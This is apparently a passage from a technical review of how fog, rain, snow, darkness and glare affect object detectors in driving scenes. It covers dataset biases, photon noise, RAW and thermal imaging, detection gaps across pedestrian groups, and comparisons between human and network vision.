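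Calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector returns, so the YOLO figures don't reflect the objects that the models miss. In the dark, YOLO11m's average recall fell to about a third while its calibration error improved slightly. A large number of wrong boxes with scores near zero can also keep calibration error low, because the average weights each range of confidence by the number of boxes in it.

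### Half of the night score rests on 79 vehicles

The losses differ greatly between classes. This table gives the range across the five detectors, with the number of labelled objects in brackets.

| Condition | Cars | Buses | Trucks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–11% (2,134) | 0% (23) | 0–12% (401) | 9–13% (238) |
| Rain | 6–15% (7,197) | 51–68% (200) | 2–39% (553) | 21–27% (1,826) |
| Snow | 0–0.5% (2,371) | 45–66% (68) | 24–40% (173) | 1–11% (778) |
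| Night | 22–34% (2,000) | 77–88% (57) | 73–91% (22) | 35–49% (829) |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that buses are the most sensitive class and cars the most stable. The result for cars is fairly reliable because it rests on thousands of objects, but the results for buses and trucks are not. All three YOLO models had a recall of 0.2273 on trucks at night, which corresponds to 5 of 22 trucks. If those 22 were a random sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 43%. The uncertainty is larger if one truck appears in several pictures.

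These small groups also have a large effect on the overall scores, because mAP50 gives each class equal weight. At night, buses and trucks make up 79 of the 2,908 labelled objects (2.7%) but determine half of the score. Recalculating the losses from the scores for cars and people alone gives different results.

| Condition | Loss over four classes | Loss over cars and people |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 3–11% |
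| Rain | 19–35% | 13–19% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–5% |
| Night | 50–63% | 27–39% |

Night remains the worst condition in this check, but the loss shrinks to roughly a third. Snow now does almost no harm, and fog harms every detector more than snow does. The order of fog and snow therefore depends on a few hundred buses and trucks.

Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain photographs, but ACDC has only 1,000, and the labels for half of those are not public. They do not explain the extra images. If some of these show other conditions, or the same scenes more than once, the rain losses could be too high or too low.

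### Why fog seems to do no harm

The near-zero loss in fog contradicts most of the evidence from rendered weather, simulators and fog chambers. The choice of baseline may explain this. The clear-weather score comes from American dashcams and the fog score from a Swiss research camera, so the images differ in country, camera and traffic as well as weather.

The clear BDD100K test photographs have about 11 labelled cars each, while the foggy ACDC photographs have about four. As in the road recordings by Bijelic and colleagues, emptier roads may make the cars easier to find. But ACDC's rain, snow and night photographs have just as few cars, so sparse traffic should raise the scores in all four conditions. It can help explain why the losses on ACDC are small, but not why detectors do best in fog.

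Training and testing a detector within ACDC removes the effect of changing datasets. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained EVA-02, a large transformer-based model, on different parts of ACDC and tested it on the validation images for each condition, including the clear ones. The scores are AP on the strict COCO scale, averaged over five training runs.

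| Training pictures from ACDC | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 32.3 |
| Clear and rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 21.5 | 31.7 |
| Clear and snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 44.5 | 21.8 | 31.9 |
| Clear and night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 37.4 | 24.5 | 32.0 |
| All conditions | 53.0 | 36.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 32.3 |

Detectors score highest on the foggy pictures in every row, far above their scores on the clear ones. This is true even of detectors trained without foggy pictures from ACDC. The one trained on clear and rainy pictures, for example, scored 51.1 in fog and 31.7 in clear weather. Fog can't make objects easier to see, so the foggy pictures must contain objects that are easier to detect.

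Shapiro and colleagues checked this by measuring the objects. The clear pictures have the highest proportion of small objects, and their objects are much smaller on average than those in the adverse pictures. Clear and night pictures also contain many more objects from the classes that EVA-02 detects poorly. Fog may have produced part of this pattern, because the distant objects it hides get no labels, so the detector is scored on the near, large ones.

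Fog might therefore have looked even more harmless if Mahin and colleagues had used ACDC's clear pictures as their baseline. A fairer comparison would compare each foggy picture with its own clear partner and count only objects of similar size and class. The 1,503 labelled clear pictures make at least part of this possible, but the comparison still wouldn't correct for differences in camera position or for objects left unlabelled because of fog.

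The small sample adds to the doubt, since each condition has only about 100 validation pictures. The fog column in Shapiro and colleagues' table is therefore based on few scenes. In Mahin and colleagues' test, a quarter of the fog score comes from 23 buses, and three of the detectors found 17 of them.

Segmentation results on the same foggy pictures do show harm. *ACDC* reports that HRNet, trained on Cityscapes, scored 80.4 on that dataset but 38.4 on ACDC's fog and 44.8 on its rain. This comparison also crosses datasets, but segmentation covers the whole image, including the distant parts that receive few boxes. Even DeepLabv3+ networks trained separately for each condition labelled people worst in fog, scoring 53.5 against 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. *ACDC* suggests that low contrast and small size combine to hide distant people. That fits the detection results, in which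 people are the only class that lost at least 9% in fog with every detector.

Adding fog to existing photographs keeps the traffic the same in the clear and foggy versions. In *Assessing the Impact of Fog on Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, da Silva and Camargo used a neural network to make BDD100K photographs look foggy. YOLOv8 trained on the original photographs had an mAP50 of 67.8 on those without added fog and 11.4 on the foggy versions.

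| Class | Unaltered images | Repainted as fog | Repainted, after training on such fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 81.0 | 24.7 | 68.7 |
| Pedestrians | 60.6 | 18.5 | 39.1 |
| Traffic lights | 62.2 | 0.5 | 46.0 |
| Traffic signs | 67.4 | 1.7 | 45.1 |

That collapse probably overstates the effect of ordinary fog. The detector reached 49.7 after training on repainted images, so most of the objects could still be detected, and much of the initial loss came from the images' unfamiliar look. Some of that look may be peculiar to the repainting network. But the repainted images keep their original boxes however thick the fog becomes, so da Silva and Camargo count the faint and distant objects that are left out of real foggy datasets.

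The two designs are biased in opposite directions. Detectors trained on clear images find the vehicles that annotators could label in ACDC's fog about as well as they find vehicles on busier American streets in sunshine, but they may not find as large a share of all the vehicles present in the fog.

The measured effect of weather also depends on which classes are tested. Detection of traffic lights and signs worsened most in the repainted fog, and neither is among the four classes that Mahin and colleagues tested.

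### Coarse tags and scarce severe weather

BDD100K gives each image one weather tag, with no measurement of visibility or rainfall, so "rainy" can mean anything from drizzle to a downpour. A network that Yu and colleagues trained to predict the dataset's weather and scene tags was right only about 50% to 60% of the time. The network's weakness may explain part of this, but a tag that is hard to predict from an image is also an imprecise description of it. Taylor and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather, but could not build a camera-based estimator that reliably distinguished fog from other weather.

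Seeing Through Fog, the collection by Bijelic and colleagues, has separate tags for the weather, the time of day and the state of the street (Ulm University, *Welcome to the DENSE datasets*), which let researchers distinguish a wet road under a dry sky from falling rain. But a tag for the type of weather cannot show how severe the weather must be before a detector begins to fail.

Severe weather is also rare in ordinary driving. The ACDC paper reports that 1,346 of the 10,000 BDD100K images with pixel labels show any of its four conditions: 765 show snow, 345 night, 213 rain and only 23 fog. It also rates the labels on these images as unreliable.

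Only 345 of the pixel-labelled images were taken at night. Yu and colleagues describe these images as a random sample from the videos and report about as many night videos as day videos, so the sample should contain thousands of night images. The labelled subset evidently differs from the full collection, and results from one may not hold for the other.

Researchers can avoid the shortage of bad-weather photographs by searching for them, but their choices then shape the test. People who look for fog on the web tend to find photographs striking enough to post. The student paper *Blind Spots in Autonomous Vision* (Kwan, 2025) used 99 photographs of traffic lights in each of rain, snow and fog. YOLOv8's mAP50 was 59.9 in clear weather, 21.7 in snow, 15.8 in fog and 12.9 in rain. Mahin and colleagues found far smaller losses in the same three conditions on ACDC. The difference is greatest in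 fog, which barely affected their detectors.

Traffic lights are small, which may account for some of the difference. But the clear-weather score comes from a separate set of images, which most likely resembled the training data more closely, so weather may not have caused all of the drop. Kwan also points out that the rain group combines light drizzle with torrential downpours.

Weather also tends to vary with place and time of day. ACDC has 401 trucks in its 490 foggy images but only 22 in its 487 night images, probably because the team recorded the foggy images on different kinds of road from the night images, or at busier hours for freight. Scoring each class separately keeps common classes from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct for differences among the trucks themselves. The trucks in fog may be lorries seen from behind on an open road, while those at night may be delivery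 vans parked between other cars.

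## Photographs taken in darkness and glare

In the tests on ACDC, detectors lost more accuracy at night than in fog, rain or snow. A camera collects less information about a scene in the dark, and brightening the picture afterwards can't restore the missing information.

### Photon noise and read noise

A camera sensor counts the photons (particles of light) that reach each pixel during an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so repeated exposures of the same wall give slightly different counts. When the average count is N, the counts typically vary by about √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N / √N = √N, which is about 32 for 1,000 photons and about 7 for 45.

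The sensor's electronics add read noise, a random error that stays the same however little light there is. If r is the read noise, measured in electrons, the ratio becomes

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

The table shows the effect of a read noise of 5 electrons, chosen for illustration.

| Photons counted | SNR, photon noise only | SNR with read noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
| 45 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
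| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

A detector depends on differences between an object and its background, and as light fades, noise hides these differences before it hides the object's brightness. Suppose a coat reflects 20% more light than the wall behind it. If the camera records 1,000 photons per pixel from the wall, the difference is 200 photons and the photon noise in that difference is √(1,000 + 1,200), or about 47. In dimmer light, with 45 photons per pixel from the wall, the difference is 9 and the noise is about 10. Averaging over many pixels reduces the noise, so a large, nearby figure can remain detectable when a small, distant one does not.

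A camera can collect more light with a longer exposure. Quadrupling the exposure time doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, but moving objects blur. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm in a thirtieth of a second. The camera can also raise its gain (the ISO setting), which brightens the picture but amplifies the signal and the photon noise equally.

The camera then turns the sensor's readings, or RAW image, into an ordinary picture. The usual steps include noise removal, colour correction, a brightness curve and compression (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026, *RAWDet-7*). These steps are meant for human viewers. Noise removal can also erase fine structure, particularly in dark areas (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *ILLRAW*).

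### How little light a detector needs

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) measured how detection declines as the number of photons falls in *Making the Discrete Continuous*. They took RAW photographs of 500 well-lit people and reduced the light in software, using a noise model that matches the camera's sensor. They made one version with the gain unchanged and another with the gain raised to compensate, as a camera on automatic would. The detector was a Cascade R-CNN trained on RAW images, and they counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5.

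| Average electrons per pixel in the person's box | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 29 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 33 | 18 | 27 |
| 14 | 10 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

Raising the gain prevents most of the loss even though it adds no photons, so most of the drop in the middle column comes from pixel values darker than those the detector saw in training. The smaller drop in the right-hand column is a better estimate of the harm done by noise. Unfamiliar pixel values may also explain part of the AegisBench result, in which no detector found anyone in the strongest low light, because Vinaykumar and Kamasani apparently did not brighten the images after darkening them.

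On real photographs, by contrast, the detector's mAP was 32 for people whose boxes averaged 3 to 34 electrons per pixel and 28 for those above about 5,000. The camera had adjusted its gain and exposure in these photographs. The people in them also differed in size, and mAP rose from 11 for the smallest people to 57 for the largest.

Pais and colleagues therefore matched each well-lit person with a person of similar size in a real dark photograph, then darkened the well-lit one to the same level. The detector scored 30 on the real dark images, 31 on simulated ones with realistic noise and 33 on simulated ones without it. Leaving out the noise makes the test slightly too easy, at least at the light levels in these photographs.

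### What ExDark shows about features in low light

The Exclusively Dark dataset (ExDark), which Loh and Chan published in 2018, contains 7,363 photographs with boxes around 23,710 objects in 12 classes, such as bicycles, cats, cups and people. Most of the photographs come from photo-sharing sites and web searches, and others come from films, existing datasets and the researchers' own cameras. Each photograph has a label for one of ten kinds of low light.

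The first tests used older programs that propose object regions from edges, gradients or patches of similar colour. The programs did worst in the darkest scenes and, more surprisingly, in scenes with several strong lamps. These brighter scenes tend to be cluttered and unevenly lit. Noise created false edges, while dark objects merged with their backgrounds. Removing the noise hardly helped. It raised the share of objects that one program covered from 53.0% to 54.9%, but lowered another's from 34.3% to 31.1% because it left block-like marks.

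Loh and Chan then trained a network to name the main object in a photograph, using different mixtures of ExDark and bright COCO images.

| Training images | Accuracy, bright | Accuracy, dark |
|---|---|---|
| Bright only | 62.8% | 43.2% |
| Dark only | 46.3% | 62.6% |
| Half of each, same total | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| All of both, twice the total | 63.3% | 63.7% |

In the last row, one network trained on all the images did slightly better on both bright and dark images than either network trained on only one kind. This weakens the suggestion that bright and dark images may need separate models.

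They also found that the network's final features for bright and dark images formed separate groups, even for the same class of object. They had expected the later layers to discard brightness. Some of the separation may reflect other differences between the datasets, since objects in ExDark are usually larger and less hidden than those in COCO. In dark images, the network often responded most strongly to lamps and other bright spots, which caused many of its mistakes.

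These experiments tested region proposals and classification, but later researchers have used ExDark to score complete detectors. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026), which relights each image before detection, reports a mean AP of 87.1%, 10.5% better than the earlier method MambaSFLNet. AP for individual classes ranged from 72.9% for tables to 98.9% for buses. ExDark has no well-lit versions of its scenes, so researchers can't use it to measure how much darkness still reduces accuracy, even when a detector scores well.

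### Pedestrians and faces at night

ExDark has few views from a moving car. NightOwls, also from 2018, supplies them in about 279,000 video frames recorded at night in three European countries. Annotators marked pedestrians in every frame and noted how hidden and how difficult each one was. The videos include the motion blur and reflections that occur when filming from a car. A newer and much smaller road dataset, GSN, has 2,031 night images, 685 of them in rain, according to *WTEFNet* (2025).

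DARK FACE contains 6,000 labelled night photographs of streets, parks and other public places. Faces are harder to detect than whole pedestrians because they cover far fewer pixels. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) compared several brightening methods on this dataset with YOLOv8 as the detector. For every method, AP fell substantially when the IoU threshold rose to 0.7. Some methods brightened the whole picture but bleached or distorted the faces, which interfered with detection.

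Low scores at the strict threshold may reflect imprecise labels as well as detector errors. An annotator who can barely see a person's outline can't place the box exactly. Pais and colleagues raise this possibility for their own data. At strict thresholds, the detector scored better on simulated dark images, whose boxes came from well-lit originals, than on real dark images.

### What RAW images preserve

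An ordinary picture stores 8 bits per colour, enough for 256 levels. A 14-bit RAW image has 16,384 levels, and its values remain proportional to the light. Several teams have therefore labelled RAW images to test whether detectors can use the information that cameras normally discard.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Bits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCALRAW | 4,259 | 3 | 12 | Daylight |
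| LOD | 2,230 | 8 | 14 | Low light, with long and short exposures |
| NOD | About 7,200 | 3 | 14 | Outdoors in low light, two cameras |
| RAOD | 25,207 | 6 | 24 | Driving by day and night |
| AODRaw | 7,785 | 62 | 14 | Nine combinations of light and weather |
| RAWDet-7 | About 32,500 | 7 | 10–24 | Four earlier sets with new labels |

The number of NOD images differs between papers. *FreqAdapt* (2026) gives 7,200, while *Dark-ISP* (2025) uses 6,678 and Fatima and colleagues use 8,363, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

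Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced AODRaw in *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* and ran the most direct comparison. Detectors usually start from a network pre-trained on a million ordinary photographs. The team tested this starting point and a network pre-trained on RAW images simulated from the same photographs. The scores are for Cascade R-CNN, in AP on the strict COCO scale.

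| Input and pre-training | All | Clear daylight | Low light | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 34.0 | 37.0 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 27.2 |
| RAW, ordinary pre-training | 33.7 | 36.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| RAW, simulated RAW pre-training | 34.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 | 36.1 | 28.4 |

RAW input helped only when the network was also pre-trained on RAW images, and the gain in low light was just 0.6 points, about the same as in clear daylight. Even this gain may not come from the RAW data, because the RAW pre-training included distillation, in which a network learns to imitate an existing one. The training for ordinary images had no equivalent step. Without distillation, the overall score with RAW input was 34.1, almost exactly the score on ordinary images.

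A detector trained on one kind of image also does worse on the other. The detector trained on ordinary images scored 34.0 on them and 28.0 on RAW images, and the one trained on RAW images scored 34.8 on them and 21.2 on ordinary images.

Wang and colleagues replaced the detector's first layer with one that is designed for RAW data and treats bright and dark areas differently. On LOD, RetinaNet scored 59.4 with ordinary images, 58.5 with plain RAW and 62.3 with the new layer. LOD's test set has only 430 images, and results varied by class. Televisions gained 12.4 points over ordinary images, while bottles lost 4.2. On AODRaw, the new layer raised a smaller Cascade R-CNN's score from 16.1 to 20.9 in low light and from 21.0 to 26.7 in normal conditions, so the benefit was again no greater in the dark.

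The number of bits seems to matter less than how the camera or software spreads brightness values across them. Fatima and colleagues tested RAW images at several bit depths on MM-Grounding-DINO, an open-vocabulary detector trained on ordinary images. It reached an AP50 of 21.5 on ordinary images but 9.2 on 12-bit RAW images with no brightness curve, because most of their values crowd near black. With a logarithmic curve that had one tuned setting, it reached 16.1 at 4 bits, 23.0 at 6 bits and 23.2 at 12 bits. The benefit of going from 6 to 12 bits might differ in a test on night images alone.

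The labels may also understate RAW's advantage. Fatima and colleagues corrected errors in the older datasets, including a label for a bicycle that wasn't there, by running a strong detector on the ordinary versions of the pictures and keeping its high-confidence boxes. An object visible only in the RAW data would get no box, so a detector would get no credit for finding it.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so it needs no lamps. On a cool night, a pedestrian in dark clothes stands out brightly against the road, and oncoming headlamps cause little glare. Pedestrians stand out less when their surroundings are close to body temperature. Thermal images also lack colour. Ordinary glass blocks heat radiation, so the camera has to be mounted outside the windscreen.

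The KAIST dataset, from 2015, has about 95,000 pairs of visible and thermal images recorded from a car by day and night. The two images in a pair don't always line up, and other researchers have since redrawn many of the bounding boxes. LLVIP, from 2021, has 15,488 closely aligned pairs from fixed cameras overlooking streets, mostly in very dark scenes.

Thermal images also help with labelling. LLVIP's annotators drew boxes around people in the thermal images and copied the boxes to the visible ones. Detectors are therefore penalised for missing pedestrians hidden by darkness, whom most night datasets leave unlabelled. YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 scored higher on LLVIP's thermal images than on its visible ones, though a little of the difference may be because the boxes fit the thermal outlines best.

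### Glare and lens flare

Bright lamps or a low sun can degrade an image even when the rest of the scene has enough light. Some of their light scatters on the windscreen or reflects between the lens elements and spreads over other parts of the image. This stray light veils the scene much as fog does and adds its own photon noise.

Suppose a pedestrian's coat sends 10 photons to each pixel and the road behind it sends 30. The difference is 20 photons, with a photon noise of √40, or about 6. If glare from a headlamp adds 400 photons per pixel to both, the difference is still 20, but the noise rises to √840, or about 29. Software can subtract the average glare but can't remove the noise it adds.

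The sensor may saturate near a lamp. Once a pixel reaches its limit, any further light gives the same reading, so edges inside the white area disappear. Wang and colleagues show a scene in which the green channel is nearly saturated but the red channel still records the outlines of objects, so a RAW image can sometimes retain part of what the glare hides.

Few detection datasets include glare, and the glare is often artificial. In *Towards safer roads*, Nguyen, Tran-Le and colleagues (2025) applied 12 effects, including sun flare, to about 50,000 driving photographs. To add flare, software locates the sky in each photograph and blends a picture of a flare into it. If the software finds no sky, it adds simulated sunlight reflecting off the windscreen. In one example with flare, the detector DETR labels a car as a bus.

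This design probably understates the effect of real glare. When the software confines the flare to the sky, it misses most cars and pedestrians, and the camera's exposure doesn't change. A low sun in front of a real car would leave road users dark or obscured by glare.

Glare can also cause false detections, as it did in AegisBench, but stray light sometimes helps a detector. *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021) contains night images in which headlamps light the road or nearby surfaces, so that a detector can learn to use this light to anticipate an approaching vehicle, as drivers do.

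### Whether detectors miss some people more often

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled people's apparent gender and age, and the skin-tone labels came from existing annotations for BDD100K. The test included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely occluded. The table gives the share of people missed at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over the detectors.

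| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed more children than adults, both by day and at night. The averages include some specialised pedestrian detectors that did very badly at night, but the gap also appears in better detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which missed 7.3% of adults and 33.8% of children at night.

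Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that darkness worsens the age gap, which grew from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points. The evidence for that growth is weak because the night figure is based on only 71 children, and testing eight detectors on the same children doesn't make the sample larger. With so few children, their true average miss rate at night could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 74%.

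Size is a likely cause of the gap, because children have smaller bounding boxes and the people the detectors missed also had smaller boxes. The team did not compare children with adults of the same size in the image, so it is unclear whether children's proportions or movements also make them harder to detect.

At night, the detectors' miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. By day there was almost no difference. Clothing, distance from the camera and street lighting could all contribute, and the study did not separate their effects.

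The detectors missed slightly fewer darker-skinned people than lighter-skinned people at night, but the average difference was not statistically significant. The night sample had only 119 darker-skinned people and may leave out those who were hardest to see, since an annotator can't judge skin tone in a very dark figure.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found the opposite pattern with DETR on FACET, a collection of photographs with labels for perceived skin tone and lighting. Recall was generally higher for people with lighter skin, and it fell for every skin tone as the researchers darkened the images. The difference in recall remained when they used 1,000 images for each tone, but the detector's confidence did not differ significantly in that test. FACET's photographs are not limited to streets, and artificial darkening doesn't reproduce how headlamps light a pedestrian, so the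 two studies don't settle how skin tone affects pedestrian detection at night.

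## Why detectors miss objects that people can still see

A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog because the fog has destroyed so much information that no observer could find the person in the image. It can also miss a pedestrian whose outline is still in the image because the network can't use what remains. Better training helps only in the second case. In the first, the car needs stronger lamps or a different sensor.

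When a detector misses an object, researchers can show people the same picture to learn whether the picture lacks the necessary information or the detector failed to use it. If people find the object, the information is there. If they don't, it may still be there, because a network may pick up traces that people can't see.

### People and networks on the same pictures

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and three neural networks could classify, but not locate, objects in photographs altered in twelve ways, including noise, blur and lower contrast. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a patch of noise that interrupts further visual processing, and clicked on one of 16 categories such as car, dog or bottle. The short exposure makes the comparison fairer to networks that process a picture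 in a single pass, but probably understates what a driver can see.

People and networks did about equally well when the pictures lost their colour, but the networks' accuracy fell faster than people's as most other distortions grew stronger. The gap was small for low contrast and large for noise, blur and rotation. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories, whereas one network, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image a bottle when the noise was strong.

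Newer models have narrowed the gap with people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and the best models beat people on most of them. The biggest gains came from training on 14 million to 940 million pictures instead of about one million. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six strange new distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. People had 2.5 seconds per picture, and the best models matched or beat the best people overall.

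Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) reached a result less favourable to models in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They applied 14 corruptions at every strength from no visible change to total loss of visual information, and tested 7,718 people online. No model matched people over the whole range, although a few did slightly better at some strengths. The distortions, range of strengths and models all differed between the studies. The human baseline doesn't explain the disagreement, because Shen and colleagues compared models with the average person, who is easier to beat than the best one.

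Two older studies compared how well people and detectors find pedestrians. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), experts who marked pedestrians in single frames of driving video, without seeing motion, did far better than any detector of the time. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) reports that the best detectors missed about eight times as many pedestrians as people did on KAIST's paired visible and thermal images, with one false box allowed per 50 images. Rothmeier and Huber could also still see the dummy car clearly in their foggy hall after the detector SSD had stopped detecting it.

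Engineers can also base requirements for vision systems on human performance. The method in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* measures how far a picture can change before people get worse at recognising cars. For brightness, the limit was 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1, so the system should keep its accuracy up to that point.

### What retraining recovers

Training a network on degraded images can also show whether they still contain usable information. Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks on one distortion each, and these networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion they had learned. Images can therefore contain usable information even when people fail to recognise what they show.

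Earlier experiments by Dodge and Karam were less encouraging. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), retrained networks performed nearly as well as people except at the strongest distortions, but in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they still performed much worse. Dodge and Karam adjusted existing networks instead of training new ones, which may explain the weaker results.

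Li and colleagues used retraining to check that their unusual distortions had left enough information to recognise the objects. A large network's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures broken into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. They suspect that the retrained network relied on cues people don't use, so the gain shows that the pictures still contain usable information but doesn't show that the network now sees as people do.

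Retraining detectors recovered most of the performance they lost on images that da Silva and Camargo had repainted with fog. It recovered much less of the gap that Yu and colleagues found between daytime and darker images, probably in part because training can't remove photon noise.

### Texture, shape and fine detail

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, whereas people go by shape. To test this, they gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, and the network ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a score of 63.9%. Noise can cover a texture while leaving the outline visible, so a network that depends on texture would fail on pictures that people still recognise.

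Training on pictures repainted in other textures makes a network rely more on shape, and Michaelis and colleagues found that it helps detectors on corrupted images. But repainting also makes the training pictures far more varied. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) finds that reliance on shape does not predict robustness. It attributes the benefit to the added variety and treats the shift towards shape as mostly a by-product.

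Adversarial training trains a network on pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, stronger adversarial training made networks rely more on shape but also made them more vulnerable to ordinary image degradation, so relying more on shape is not enough to make a network robust. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise calls the causal link between shape reliance and robustness "only a hypothesis". The experiments establish that these networks prefer texture, but not that this preference makes them fail in bad conditions.

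A related explanation is that networks depend on fine detail, which blur removes and noise obscures. Geirhos and colleagues filtered pictures to keep only coarse structure in some and only fine detail in others. The networks did much worse than people on both. Their poor results on the fine-detail pictures suggest that reliance on fine detail is not the whole problem, although those pictures were also close to uniform grey, so low contrast may have contributed. Networks trained on blurred pictures did better than people on blurred pictures, so their design does not prevent them from using coarse structure.

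### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put features on a common scale. During training, each layer records the mean and spread of every feature. After training, it subtracts the stored mean from each new value and divides by the stored spread.

Suppose a feature that responds to edges has a mean of 10 and a spread of 2 in clear pictures. The edge of a car gives a response of 14, which the normalization layer converts to (14 − 10) / 2 = 2, a strong signal. If fog shrinks every response to 40% of its old value, the mean falls to 4, the spread to 0.8 and the car's edge to 5.6. The layer still uses the mean and spread stored from clear pictures and returns (5.6 − 10) / 2 = −2.2. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so the edge disappears, even though it stands out from the other responses as clearly as before.

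Recomputing the mean and spread on foggy pictures makes the result (5.6 − 4) / 0.8 = 2 again. If a real network's means and spreads are recomputed while every learned weight stays the same, any gain in accuracy must come from correcting the mismatch. Recomputing them can't restore edges that noise has obscured.

Pais and colleagues found that raising the gain prevented most of the loss with darkened people, which fits this explanation. But the new brightness also suited the detector's learned filters better, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the stored averages from that of the filters.

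Vision transformers usually normalise each picture using that picture's own averages, not averages stored from training. When trained on the same million pictures, they beat standard convolutional networks on the altered pictures in Geirhos and colleagues' tests. This also fits the idea that stored averages contribute to the failures, but the two designs differ in many other ways.

### Conditions missing from the training pictures

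The simplest explanation, and the one with the most direct causal support, is that training pictures rarely show the conditions in which detectors fail. Geirhos and colleagues kept the network design the same and changed only the training pictures. A network trained on eight kinds of picture, including several distortions but excluding one type of noise, reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on that noise, where guessing would give about 6%. A network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. The benefit was also narrow, since a network trained on scattered black and white pixels still performed close to guessing on another kind of noise that looks much the same to people.

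Recent models may do well on ImageNet-C partly because their training images had similar damage. Li and colleagues found pictures with noise, blur and weather effects like the benchmark's in a large web collection used for training. This can't fully explain the results, though, since the best models also did well on the six invented distortions, which are unlikely to appear on the web.

These explanations may be compatible. A network trained on too few foggy pictures may fail in fog because its averages are unsuitable and it depends on textures that fog hides. But a lack of examples doesn't explain every drop in performance, since detectors trained on thousands of night pictures still do worse at night.

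### Background is the default answer

A classifier in these experiments has to name one of the categories, however poor the picture, whereas a detector can report no object at all. For a picture of 640 × 480 pixels, RetinaNet scores 163,206 candidate boxes, and almost all of them contain only background, so it learns in training to treat a region as background unless the evidence for an object is strong. When fog weakens that evidence, the detector will probably report nothing.

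*What's in the Black Box?*, by Miller and colleagues, traced each missed object to the step inside the detector that caused the miss, using detectors trained on COCO and a confidence threshold of 0.3. The table gives the share of misses at each step, on COCO and on the dark photographs of ExDark.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, COCO | RetinaNet, ExDark |
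|---|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| The detector moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| No class reached the threshold | 58.2% | 54.0% | 77.9% | 66.9% |
| The object got the wrong class | 12.2% | 23.0% | 9.5% | 20.4% |
| A worse box with a higher score displaced a good one | 7.1% | 13.6% | 6.6% | 12.7% |

In most misses, the detector had a well-placed box but gave it too low a score. Stronger backbones hardly changed this proportion. Both detectors missed a slightly smaller share of objects in ExDark than in COCO, but ExDark has fewer classes and larger objects, so this doesn't show that darkness is harmless.

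Miller and colleagues found that about half of the objects missed on COCO had no box that nearly matched them, while about 40% had a badly placed one. Errors in SHIFT's simulated fog and rain suggest that bad weather may raise the share of missed objects with no nearly matching box.

Detectors do not always give lower scores to objects that are harder to see. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) describes simulated scenes in which clutter hides a named object from the camera. As the share of scenes with a visible target fell from 52% to 16%, the average confidence of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, rose slightly from 0.48 to 0.51. Two other models, OWLv2 and SAM 3, tended to give lower scores to less visible objects.

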